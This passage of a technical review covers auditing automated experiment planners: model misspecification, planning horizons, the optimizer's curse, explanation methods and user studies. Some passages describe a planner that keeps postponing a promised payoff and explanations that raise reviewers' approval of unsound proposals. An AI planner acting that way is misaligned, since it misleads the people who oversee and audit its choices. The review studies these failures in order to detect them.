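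The two risks also compound. With a flip probability of only 5%, the calibration plan yields 0.714 bits, and the second run then needs a 52% chance of happening instead of 34%. A reviewer who checks each threshold separately could approve a plan that fails when both risks are considered together.

The 12% threshold depends on measuring success in bits. If the laboratory only wants the most likely answer, the calibration plan is right with probability 1 − *f*, where *f* is the flip probability. Two crude readings give the right answer 80% of the time if the laboratory tosses a coin when they disagree, so calibrating first is better until *f* reaches 20%. Between 12% and 20%, the calibration plan gives more right answers, but the greedy plan gives more information because the laboratory knows it is uncertain when the two readings disagree. *TestBED* (2026), a benchmark of experimental design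 methods, also reports that methods with similar information gain can differ substantially in how useful their data are afterwards. The reviewer should therefore ask what the laboratory will do with the answer before applying a threshold in bits.

Repeating the calibration at the end of the campaign shows whether the polarity changed, but only after the money has been spent. Records of past calibrations can help earlier. If flips are independent, about 23 pairs of successive calibrations without a flip would rule out a flip rate of 12% at the usual 5% level. A laboratory with only three such pairs knows very little about drift, even if the instrument has looked stable.

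### When the model is wrong in ways nobody listed

Reviewers can identify and measure drift, but other kinds of model misspecification are harder to see. Experimental design is unusually vulnerable to them because, as Rainforth and colleagues point out, the same model both chooses the data and interprets them. The posterior measures uncertainty within the model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right, so an adaptive procedure occasionally keeps choosing similar designs and produces a poor dataset.

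Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, illustrate this with a search for two hidden signal sources. When the model was right, standard Bayesian design concentrated its measurements around both sources. When some readings could be corrupted and the model didn't allow for it, the method's estimates of which areas needed more exploration were wrong, and it failed to locate the sources. Their alternative replaces the usual likelihood with a loss function that can give less weight to readings far from the model's predictions. It also uses this loss to choose designs, and it located both sources. Overall, it performed about as well as the standard method when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong. Giving less weight to those readings has a drawback for an auditor, because they may be the first sign that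 the model is wrong.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain how the choice of data interacts with a wrong model. Call the true value at some setting *t*, the prediction of the best model available *b*, and the prediction of the model fitted to the data *p*. The squared error then splits into three parts:

(*p* − *t*)² = (*b* − *t*)² + (*p* − *b*)² + 2(*b* − *t*)(*p* − *b*)

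No choice of experiments can change the first part of the error, which is the gap between the truth and the best available model. The second part comes from having limited data. The third depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction. If the truth is 10 and the best available model predicts 9, a fit that predicts 8 has a squared error of 4, while a fit that predicts 10 has none, although both are equally far from the best model. Tang and colleagues average the squared error over the settings in which the model will be used. They also prove an upper bound on the error that grows when the training data under-represent those settings. The expected information gain (EIG) has no term for representativeness or for the direction of the errors, so a campaign can score highly and still produce a model that predicts badly in the settings where it will be used.

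One remedy is to add the suspected error to the model. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes augmenting the model so that it comes closer to the process that generates the data. In the calibration example, the laboratory would add the flip probability as another unknown, and the planner's score would then include the risk of drift. This works only for errors that someone has thought of.

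A wrong planning model does less harm if the laboratory analyses its data with a better one. Rainforth and colleagues note that, in theory, a correct analysis model protects the conclusions even if the model that chose the experiments was wrong. The laboratory may still have wasted some runs. In practice, the analysis model is rarely correct either. Besides varying the inputs, a reviewer can ask for the plan's value under two or three different models and be suspicious of a plan that is best under only one.

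### Whether longer plans suffer more from a wrong model

Look-ahead builds each imagined result on the last, but a wrong model can still hurt it less than it hurts greedy choice, depending on which assumption is wrong. In the calibration example, drift ruins the calibration plan and doesn't affect the crude readings. But if the crude reading is actually right only half the time, the greedy plan gains nothing, while the calibration plan still gains 1 bit.

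*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a theoretical argument for planning over a shorter horizon when data are scarce. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. The planner weights a reward *k* steps ahead by γ*ᵏ*, so a larger discount factor γ means a longer horizon, often taken as 1/(1 − γ) steps. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to 2 steps and 0.99 to 100.

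The first step in the analysis is to count the policies that could be optimal if the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not. When the discount factor γ is 0, the only such policy, barring ties, is to take the highest immediate reward. Raising γ can only add policies, and near 1 almost any policy is optimal for some set of transition probabilities. Errors in the estimated probabilities can therefore make a far-sighted planner choose almost any policy, but they don't affect a greedy planner, which doesn't use those probabilities.

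Their second theorem limits the loss from planning with an estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ *R*(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2*R* / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2*SAP*/δ) / 2*n*]

Here γ₀ is the true discount factor, *R* the largest reward, *S* and *A* the numbers of states and actions, *P* the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and *n* the number of times each action was observed in each state. The first term bounds the loss from looking less far ahead than the problem requires, and it shrinks as γ rises. The second bounds the loss from using an estimated model, and it grows with γ. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the second term by at least 25, and offsetting that would take at least 625 times as much data. The actual loss can be much smaller than these bounds.

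In simulations of 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, the best planning factor was on average well below the true value of 0.99, and it rose as the planner got more data. Jiang and colleagues also tested choosing the factor by cross-validation, which estimates one model from part of the data, plans with it, and scores the plan in a second model estimated from the rest. This came close to the best fixed factor at every amount of data, but they warn that a small second dataset can favour short horizons too much.

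This result does not transfer directly to Bayesian experimental design. The planner behind it treats its best estimate of the model as the truth, whereas a Bayesian planner averages over the posterior and so already allows for some of the error. But this averaging does not protect against possibilities the model excludes, such as a polarity flip when the model assumes that polarity is fixed.

Lee, Eriksson and colleagues (2020) tested this second kind of error in *Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization*. Their planner searched for the minimum of a one-dimensional function with seven evaluations, looking one to five steps ahead. When they drew the functions from the planner's own model, looking further ahead gave better results. When they drew functions that were much smoother or much rougher than the model assumed, the ranking reversed and the one-step rule did best. With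 2,000 repetitions, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the mismatches were large and deliberate, and the goal was to find a low function value rather than to gain information.

Other work on Bayesian optimisation favours a short look-ahead over none. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) argues that even a short horizon is beneficial, although model errors accumulate as the horizon grows. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) found that longer rollouts did not always help and suggests horizons of two or three steps. Its multi-step trees, however, tended to perform better with longer horizons, so the planning method matters as well as the horizon.

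Simulated control tasks show a similar limit. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on each of the four tasks tested. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual six reduced performance on three of the tasks by 8.8% to 85.8%, even though the planner restarted from a real observation at every step.

No study appears to have directly compared how much information far-sighted and greedy methods gain when their assumptions are wrong. Barlas and colleagues and Tang and colleagues study designs chosen one at a time. In the nearest test of a far-sighted method, *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained a design policy to locate a hidden source, then drew the source's position from a different prior. As the new prior moved further from the original, the policy's total expected information gain fell to essentially zero. A version that updated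 the policy partway through, using the results so far, still gained information. The test included no greedy rule, so it shows that a fixed policy can be fragile but not that it is more fragile than greedy choice.

A learned policy can also fall short when the model is exactly right. In a survey comparing baskets of goods, Hedman and colleagues found a total EIG of about 13.3 for a greedy method and between 10.2 and 11.5 for the learned policy. They attribute this to abrupt changes in the likelihood, which trap the training in poor solutions. In another survey, on preferences for earlier or later payments, the learned policy did slightly better than the greedy method, at about 4.8 against 4.5. They also let a policy trained for 20 questions continue to 40. From question 16 onwards, it gained at most about 1.0 more on average, compared with at least 4.2 for a version they had updated twice.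 If a laboratory extends a campaign, the approved policy may therefore perform poorly on the extra runs.

Checking a model's predictions one step at a time is not enough to approve a long plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on a simulated task of reaching a distant goal. The version with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst planner. The versions also differed in how much history they used, and three are too few to tell whether that explains the result. A reviewer can still ask for a test that matches the plan's length. If the plan covers five runs, the model should predict the results of past five-run sequences without seeing the intermediate results.

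### Why the winning plan promises too much

Even when the model is correct, a plan chosen for having the highest estimate tends to deliver less than promised. Suppose ten plans are each worth 1.0, and the planner estimates each one independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.31. If the planner reports that highest estimate, the laboratory receives about 0.31 less than promised on average.

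Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is larger when the alternatives are closer in true value. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with three equally good options, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 if they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

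The same bias inflates the top score under a greedy rule, but it usually affects look-ahead more because look-ahead compares more alternatives. With 1,000 equally good plans and the same independent noise, the top score would be about 1.65. Real plans share many experiments, so their errors are partly shared and the exaggeration is smaller. But the designs in a scenario tree can overfit the tree's own simulated results, which inflates the later payoff before the planner compares first steps.

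A reviewer can check for this by valuing the winning plan again on fresh simulations. In the example, the new estimate averages 1.0, so the apparent advantage disappears. The reviewer should keep this second figure even if it is disappointing, because rerunning all ten plans and taking the new highest one repeats the problem. Another option is to move each estimate towards the average before choosing, by an amount that depends on its noise. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. If the true values of the plans vary as much as the noise does, each estimate should move halfway to the average, so 1.31 becomes about 1.15.

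Fresh simulations remove errors caused by random sampling, but not errors in the model. If the ten estimates differ because of wrong assumptions, the winner is the plan those assumptions favor most. Simulating that plan again with the same model gives 1.31 again, with a small margin of error that makes the estimate look reliable. Only a different model or real results can reveal the error.

### Holding a promise to a date

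A planner can also keep postponing a promised payoff. Suppose it always looks three runs ahead and the laboratory sets no end date. It can do an irrelevant experiment today and plan to calibrate in the next run and take the precise reading in the one after, for a total of 1 bit. Calibrating today also gives 1 bit over the three runs, so the two plans tie. If the planner chooses the irrelevant experiment, it faces the same tie at the next run, and it could repeat that choice forever without making an arithmetic error. A fixed end date prevents this, because with two runs left the planner can gain 1 bit only by calibrating and then taking the precise reading. Discounting later gains also breaks the tie.

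*Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality*, an opinion piece, uses the term "validation debt" for the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much it has actually been checked. Postponed payoffs build up this debt through a series of steps that each look reasonable. The remedy is for the written follow-up plan to include the predicted gain and the run by which it should arrive, much as trial regulators ask for simulation reports in advance. A missed deadline is then visible within a single campaign, and the planner has to justify a new deadline.

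The size of the gain is much harder to audit, because one campaign's realised gain is noisy. Like the gain from a single run, it can even be negative, for example when the results cast doubt on a hypothesis of which the laboratory was 95% sure. Averages over many campaigns are more reliable, but they take a long time to collect. Suppose realised gains have a standard deviation of 1 nat (1.44 bits) around their true average and the planner overstates that average by 0.3 nats. A one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting this needs

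[(1.645 + 0.842) × 1 / 0.3]² ≈ 69 campaigns

At one campaign a month, that would take nearly six years. Detecting an overstatement of 0.1 nats would take about 620 campaigns, while detecting one of a full nat would take only seven. Testing whether the planner beats the greedy rule is harder because each campaign can follow only one of them. Detecting an advantage of 0.3 nats would take about 138 campaigns per rule, with each campaign randomly assigned to a rule.

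The audit also needs a measure of gain that the planner's model can't distort. Suppose the polarity flips 15% of the time, but the model omits this and assigns 99% probability to whatever answer the precise reading indicates. The recorded entropy falls by 0.92 bits in every campaign, as predicted, even in campaigns that reach the wrong answer. If the laboratory later learns the truth, it can score each campaign by log₂ of the ratio of the true answer's final probability to its initial probability. With a correct model, this score averages to the EIG. With this model, a campaign scores 0.99 bits if its answer is right and −5.64 bits if it is wrong, so the average is about zero.

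Many laboratories never learn the truth, or learn it years later. They can still score the model on the results they see by recording, before each run, the probability it assigns to each possible result. If results assigned a 5% probability occur in 20% of runs, the model is wrong, and a few dozen runs are usually enough to detect this.

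## Methods that explain a choice by its expected future results

Records of past campaigns can show how far to trust a planner's predictions, but not why it proposed a particular experiment. Most research on explaining such choices deals with game-playing agents, robots and industrial controllers, so it applies to experiments mainly by analogy. The work most relevant to laboratories explains Bayesian optimisation, but it covers only one-step scores.

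### Dividing a one-step score among the settings

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) presents ShapleyBO, a method that divides a proposed trial's acquisition score among the parameters the trial sets. It uses *Shapley values*, a game theory tool for dividing a joint payoff among players. A parameter's share is the change in the expected score from fixing that parameter at its proposed value, averaged over every order in which the parameters could be fixed.

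In an invented example, a trial of a wearable back support sets two parameters, the help it gives with lifting and with lowering, and a lower score is better. The average score over all settings is 8. Fixing only the lifting help at its proposed value brings the average to 5, fixing only the lowering help brings it to 7, and fixing both gives the proposal's score of 2. The lifting help changes the score by −3 if it is fixed first and by −5 if it is fixed second, so its share is the average, −4. The same calculation gives the lowering help a share of −2. The two shares add up to −6, the whole difference between the proposal's score and the average.

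The method is most informative when the score is itself a sum. A common acquisition function, the confidence bound, is *m* − λ·*se*, where *m* is the predicted result, *se* is the model's uncertainty about it and λ is a weight that the user chooses. Shapley values of a sum are sums of Shapley values, so the share φ of parameter *j* splits in the same way:

φⱼ(*m* − λ·*se*) = φⱼ(*m*) − λ·φⱼ(*se*)

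A reviewer can then see whether a setting was proposed because the model predicts a good result there or because its predictions for that region are uncertain. An extended version adds a term for measurement noise, which more experiments cannot remove. In a test where the noise depended almost entirely on the first of two parameters, the noise share averaged −87.3 for that parameter and 0.2 for the other, matching the test's design.

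Rodemann and colleagues also tested whether the shares help a human partner decide when to overrule the optimiser. They used data from 15 people who had lifted a 2 kg load in a soft exosuit and said which of two settings they preferred. They built a model of each person's preferences from these answers and ran 40 simulated rounds of personalisation on it. For all 15 people, the team that used Shapley values did better than the optimiser alone, the partner alone and two teams with other rules for intervening. The advantage was statistically significant for 10 of the 15.

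But the human partners were simulated too. Each was a second Bayesian optimiser with 90 earlier data points, while the first optimiser started with three. The partner accepted a proposal if the ratio of the two parameters' shares was within a factor of two of the ratio in its own calculations. When the partner had far fewer data points, every team did worse than the optimiser working alone. The test therefore shows that a well-informed program can use the shares to decide when to intervene, but not whether a person would understand them.

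The shares can't explain a choice made for the sake of later steps, because they add up to a one-step score. In the calibration example, the three kinds of run score 0, 0 and 0.278 bits, an average of 0.093. The calibration scores 0.093 below that average, so its shares would sum to −0.093. When the planner maximises the score, a negative sum explains why the laboratory should not do the run.

The usual purpose of exploring is to inform later decisions, but the uncertainty term doesn't measure how much an experiment will do so. Its weight, λ, is fixed rather than calculated from the experiments that remain, so the term counts just as much on the last run of a campaign, when there is nothing left to inform. The shares can also make a one-step rule look like a plan to explore first and exploit afterwards. Rodemann and colleagues found that, with a large λ, uncertainty drove the early choices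 and expected results drove the later ones. This shift happened simply because uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

One could instead divide a look-ahead value among the calibration's settings. The shares would show which settings matter, but not which later run makes them informative about the hypothesis.

### Predicting what happens at each future step

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It usually stores a single number for each action, the expected total of all future rewards, so the timing is lost. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, recover it with one prediction for each future step. They call these predictions *expected future outcomes*:

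O*ₕ*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *o* at step *h*, starting in state *s* with action *a* and following the policy afterwards

The outcome *o* can be any quantity the user cares about, such as the reward or whether some event occurs. For a campaign of experiments, *s* would be the current posterior, *a* the proposed design and *o* the information gained. The predictions add up to the total value, except for a remainder *c* that lies beyond the last predicted step *H*:

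total value = O₀ + γO₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹O*ₕ*₋₁ + *c*, with the last subscript *h* equal to *H* and |*c*| ≤ γᴴ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor and outcomes lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ten predicted steps, the remainder can be as large as 3.5, while the total can't exceed 10. An explanation that looks complete can therefore leave out about a third of the possible value. A campaign with a fixed end date has no remainder if the predictions cover every run.

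The test environment was a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, and a failed move still uses fuel. Refuelling is comparable to a calibration because it gives no reward itself but makes later rewards possible. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a pickup most likely at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12, and the rewards for pickup and drop-off from step 18 onwards. Comparing the two sets of predictions shows the fuel level at which the policy changes its strategy, which the total value alone would not show.

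The same predictions support a *contrastive explanation*, which answers "why this action and not that one?" by comparing the expected outcomes of both. In one state, the policy drove south directly to the passenger, despite a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east would have meant refuelling first. The comparison showed that both routes had a similar eventual risk of running out, but the eastern route brought its rewards later and required more movement and fuel.

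Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact values, which they could compute because the taxi's world is small. Over the states visited in 10,000 episodes, the typical error in an event's probability was between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points. A pickup happens only once in an episode, so most of the true probabilities are near zero, which makes a small average error easier to achieve. Depending on the event, the largest errors ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points for actions the policy chose and from 21 to 78 for actions it didn't choose. A contrastive explanation needs both kinds of prediction, and the predictions are less reliable for the alternative the reviewer is asking about.

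These predictors are trained separately from the policy, so they describe the likely results of its choices but don't influence them. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) builds the predictions into the agent. For each action, the agent's network outputs the next *N* expected rewards and one number for all later rewards, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum. In the paper's introductory example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one per step, or up to a chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the totals are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The step-by-step predictions, (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26), show that the two routes have the same undiscounted reward and differ only in when it arrives.

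Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari video games to make these predictions. In one training run per game with 25 predicted steps, the retrained agents scored 399, 1,444 and 2,756 points, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training was about 10% slower. The retrained agents' total predicted values were also close to the originals'. A correct total is weaker evidence than the taxi test, because errors at different steps can cancel out and leave the timing wrong.

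In a fourth game, Seaquest, the comparison was between firing now and doing nothing. The difference in expected reward spiked once in favour of firing, then once in favour of waiting, and was close to zero afterwards, so waiting only delayed the reward by a few steps. A reviewer who suspects that a planner is postponing its reward would want this kind of comparison.

### The calibration plans, run by run

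Applied to the calibration example with three runs available, the method gives the following expected gains about the hypothesis, in bits:

| Plan | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, crude, crude | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.133 | 0.594 |
| Calibrate, precise, spare run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crude, calibrate, precise | 0.278 | 0 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Irrelevant run, calibrate, precise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

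(The first row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) The last three plans have the same total, so a reviewer can't tell them apart if the planner reports only totals. The separate columns show that the second plan finishes a run early and that the fourth does nothing useful on the first day.

A reviewer can also use the table to detect a postponed gain if the planner recalculates the table after every run and keeps the old versions. Under the second plan, the table calculated after the calibration should show the 1 bit in the next run. If it still shows the bit two runs away, the reviewer can see the delay without understanding anything else about the system.

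The reviewer needs to compare the plan with one that omits the calibration but is otherwise the same, because a single row of the table doesn't show that the precise reading depends on the calibration. A crude reading followed by a precise one gains 0.278 bits and then nothing, because the polarity is still unknown. The precise reading therefore needs the calibration to gain 1 bit. The planner could also list the information gained about the polarity as a second outcome. This would be 1 bit for the calibration, which would show what that run contributes even though its current entry is zero.

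The entries also depend on how the later experiments are chosen. In the earlier case of two switches, calibrating one of them first has expected gains of 0, 0 and 1 if the laboratory then follows the best plan, but 0, 0.278 and 0.182 if it then follows the greedy rule. Each set of gains accurately explains the first run under its own policy, and the relevant set is the one for the policy the laboratory will actually follow.

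Averages leave out some of what a follow-up plan would show. For example, an alloy run in window one gains 0.25 bits on average, but no single run gains that amount. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest predicting the whole distribution of outcomes as a next step.

No published study appears to have produced such a table for a policy that chooses experiments. The closest thing in that literature is a plot of a simulated campaign. Rossa and colleagues plot where each of their learned policies takes its measurements and suggest that these plots can help interpret the strategies. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes one campaign from a policy that searches many factors for the few that affect a result. Early designs varied widely, later ones kept returning to a subset of factors, and the posterior settled on one active factor. The paper describes this as a move from exploration to targeted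 experiments. As with the Shapley shares, a greedy rule could produce the same pattern. A plot of one campaign shows what the policy did after one set of results, but not what it would have gained by starting differently.

The table should be easier to produce for experiments than for taxis or video games, because the planner already has a model that can simulate campaigns. The simulations used to value a whole plan would only have to record the entropy after each run as well as at the end. Where exact posteriors take too much computation, one could compute the score that Foster and colleagues use for training for the first run, then for the first two, and so on, and use the differences to estimate each run's gain. Because that score has a ceiling, a campaign whose score is close to it would appear to gain almost nothing from its last runs.

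### Policies written as rules

Another approach replaces the network with a policy that a person can read. In the calibration example, the whole look-ahead policy fits in three rules. It takes the precise reading if the polarity is known, calibrates if the polarity is unknown and at least one more run will follow, and otherwise takes the crude reading. The second rule includes the reason for calibrating, and it works only because the number of remaining runs is an input. Without that input, the policy might calibrate on the last day, when no later run can benefit.

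Rules like these can come from *distillation*, which trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It trains the tree on situations that the tree reaches as well as those that the original policy reaches, because one small mistake by the tree soon leads to situations that the original never reached.

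If the tree agrees with the original policy on 95% of individual choices, and disagreements are independent, the two agree on an entire ten-run campaign only 60% of the time. The average can also hide the choices that matter most here. If a policy calibrates once in every twenty runs, a tree that never calibrates but copies everything else also agrees 95% of the time, yet it omits every choice the reviewer wanted explained. Auditors should therefore report agreement separately for proposals with a large immediate shortfall, along with the total EIG of each policy over simulated campaigns.

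A laboratory can avoid the problem of matching the tree to the network by discarding the network and using the tree to choose experiments. Differences between the two may then reduce performance, but they are not errors in the explanation, because the tree is the policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled expert networks into several kinds of small program and found that no single kind gave the best balance of readability and performance across tasks, so a laboratory would have to measure the loss for its own problem.

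The method closest to planning experiments comes from *active feature acquisition*, in which a system decides which measurements to take on each case, such as a patient, before making a prediction. Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025), in *Information Templates*, build a small library of templates, each a set of measurements that are informative together. At every step, a policy picks the template with the lowest sum of expected prediction error and remaining cost, then takes the cheapest measurement in it that hasn't been taken yet. They then distil the policy into a tree with explicit "acquire if" rules.

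Templates suit a calibration because a template containing both the calibration and the precise reading would score well. A reviewer can see from the chosen template which measurements are supposed to follow. The template is less specific than a follow-up plan, since it doesn't include what happens after each possible result, and the policy may switch templates after any measurement. Huang and colleagues prove that the value they calculate for the best template is a lower bound on what an optimal policy could achieve. They accept that limiting the choice to templates can reduce performance somewhat in return for speed and readability.

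*Dynamic Memory for Interpretable Sequential Optimisation* (Chennu, Martin and colleagues, 2022) measures a similar trade-off in a system that repeatedly chooses among versions of an online service while customers' preferences change. The system keeps just enough past data to support a statistical test of which version is better, so that a manager can follow the evidence. In simulations, a rival method that adapts faster had 40% to 60% lower *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best version, but its stated confidence fluctuated 10% to 50% more. Chennu and colleagues assume that people find steadier evidence easier to interpret, but the simulations did not test this.

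Readable rules don't always perform worse. *FunBO* (Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues, 2024) searches for new acquisition functions written as short computer programs. A language model proposes a variation on two earlier programs, and the software tests it by running complete optimisation campaigns. Programs score higher for getting close to the true optimum and for reaching it in fewer trials. FunBO searches for these programs directly instead of imitating a network, so they have no original to match.

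One program it found combines two standard rules, with an extra term that favours uncertain settings. On a function with many local optima, both standard rules got stuck after a few trials, while the new one kept searching and found the optimum. When trained on variants of a single function, the programs did about as well as or better than MetaBO, an acquisition function stored in a neural network. A general-purpose program did slightly worse than MetaBO on two tasks of tuning machine-learning software. The search takes a lot of computation, though, and its results vary in quality. Aglietti and colleagues needed several attempts to find a program that worked well across different kinds of function.

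Each of these programs calculates a score from the model's current predictions, so a reviewer can recompute it as easily as a greedy score. But the search selected the program for its results over whole campaigns, and the extra term is there because programs with it did well in training. The reviewer can verify that the laboratory followed the rule and can test the rule on new simulated campaigns. The formula includes no later experiments, however, so the reviewer can't learn from it what a particular low-scoring trial is for. Unlike the readable programs, MetaBO's network at least receives the trial number and total budget as inputs.

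### Reasons in words

Language models can turn any of these explanations into ordinary sentences. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a question about a trained controller, one language model selects an explanation tool, and another describes the output. The tools can show which inputs influenced an action, predict rewards over time by running a simulation, or simulate an alternative. With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, the system matched 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of tool. With the smallest model tested, it matched 88.7%.

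The controller in the study runs two pumps that set the water levels in connected tanks. At one point the level in the first tank moves away from its target before approaching it, an immediate loss that a reviewer might well question. The user can ask what would happen if the controller did the opposite. In the simulation, that removed the problem in the first tank but worsened it in the second, and overall control got worse. The comparison is a good contrastive explanation of a choice that looks bad at first.

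The simulation provides the evidence here, and a reviewer could rerun it without relying on the written explanations. Those explanations have weaker support. Kim and colleagues measured how often the system picked the right tool, but judged the explanations only by reading them. The prompt also includes a description of the tanks and an instruction to relate the results to it. Some of what the language model writes may therefore be general knowledge about tanks, which would sound just as plausible if the controller had acted for another reason. When the explanation describes a distilled tree, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, the tree may not match the policy, and the explanation may also misdescribe the tree.

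The problem is harder when a language model proposes the experiment and writes down its reasoning. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the choice. A sound argument for a calibration is not evidence of faithfulness, because a model that chose the calibration out of habit could write the same argument. A reviewer can test faithfulness by changing the facts in the request. Suppose the stated reason is that the polarity is unknown and a precise reading will follow. The reviewer can resubmit the request once with the polarity given and once with only one run left. The proposal should change to a precise reading in the first case and a crude one in the second. If the model still asks for a calibration with one run left, the later reading cannot have determined the choice. If the proposal changes, the stated facts matter, although other influences may matter too. Repeating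 each version several times guards against random variation in the model's answers.

Compare two reasons for the same run:

- "Calibrating now will make the rest of the campaign more reliable."
- "Calibrating gains 0 bits now. A precise reading in run 2 will gain 1 bit, or 0 bits if we skip the calibration."

The first explanation is persuasive, but it applies equally to calibrating a switch that affects nothing. The second commits the planner to a particular run, a size and a contrast, so a reviewer can recompute it beforehand and check afterwards whether the precise reading was taken. Experiments with people would be needed to learn which explanation a busy reviewer finds more convincing.

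Even the second reason might not be the system's own. A software fault could produce the request for a calibration, and a separate explanation tool could then correctly calculate that calibrating is worth 1 bit. The calibration run is just as useful whatever prompted it, provided that the precise reading follows. But a system that requested the calibration by accident is no more likely to request the precise reading next, so the laboratory would have to schedule that reading itself.

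## Experiments with people who judge recommendations and plans

Developers of explanation methods rarely test them on people. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways of explaining Bayesian optimisation and found only one that its developers had tested on people. They then ran their own study, which was about boiled eggs but is still probably the closest anyone has come to testing the reviewer's task.

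### Tuning an egg cooker

Chakraborty and colleagues asked 213 people recruited online to soft-boil eggs on a simulated machine with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. For each egg, an optimiser recommended a value for every setting. Some were deliberately wrong, and participants had up to five attempts to correct them. After each attempt, they saw whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

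Each participant first cooked three eggs using only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation added. The explanation listed the settings to leave alone and showed how to adjust the others. A third of the participants saw it as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as sentences. Participants produced a perfect egg in 185 of 639 tasks (29%) without explanations and in 344 of 639 (54%) with them. With explanations, they also needed fewer attempts and rated the work as less mentally demanding.

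The three formats did about equally well. The paper's title claims a little more than its data support. Only 71 people used each format, and individual success rates varied so much that the study could easily have missed a true gap of ten percentage points between two formats.

The rise from 29% to 54% is too large to be chance, but practice may account for part of it. The block without explanations always came first, so participants had already cooked three eggs and a training egg by the second block. The eggs differed enough that nobody could reuse old settings, but people could still have learned how the machine responds. The study had no group that cooked all six eggs without explanations, which would have shown how much practice contributes.

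The explanations also contained most of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the optimiser recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the right value was 0.7. The written explanation gave a range of 0.6 to 0.7 for that ratio, and ranges of one or two degrees for two temperatures. Together, these ranges cover about one in 3,000 of the combinations the machine allowed for those three settings. A hint that good should help people whether it comes as a chart or a sentence. Someone reviewing a calibration also needs to know the purpose of the run, which a range of settings can't show.

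Participants never had to approve or refuse anything. They couldn't accept a recommendation unchanged, because the machine started only after they changed at least one setting. They also saw the result of every attempt immediately, whereas a reviewer who approves a calibration learns nothing about the hypothesis until a later run.

Trust also rose, from 58.6 to 61.2 points on a standard questionnaire. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the recommendations rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, but their scores on the questionnaire's scale for understanding and predictability barely changed. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just succeeded may think they understand more than they do.

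### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Higher trust in advice is an improvement only if the advice is reliable. Chakraborty and colleagues report that, among successful results, 55.7% of participants tried only values within the explained ranges and 44.3% also tried others. They report no evidence of over-reliance, but their experiment could hardly have detected it, because over-reliance means following wrong advice and all their explanations were accurate.

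They describe earlier research on this question as mixed. Explanations alone don't always stop people from accepting wrong advice. Their effect depends on how hard the task is and how much effort the explanation takes to process. Explanations that use examples may lead to more over-reliance than those that list the important features.

A study of reliance has to include wrong advice and count the responses to it separately. Suppose reviewers see 80 sound proposals and 20 unsound ones, and approve 60% of each kind. They make 56 correct decisions, approving 48 sound proposals and rejecting 8 unsound ones. Then the planner adds a reassuring explanation to every proposal, and they approve 80% of each kind. They now make 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions, but they are no better at telling the two kinds apart. They also approve 16 unsound proposals instead of 12. With 50 proposals of each kind, they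 would have made 50 correct decisions both times.

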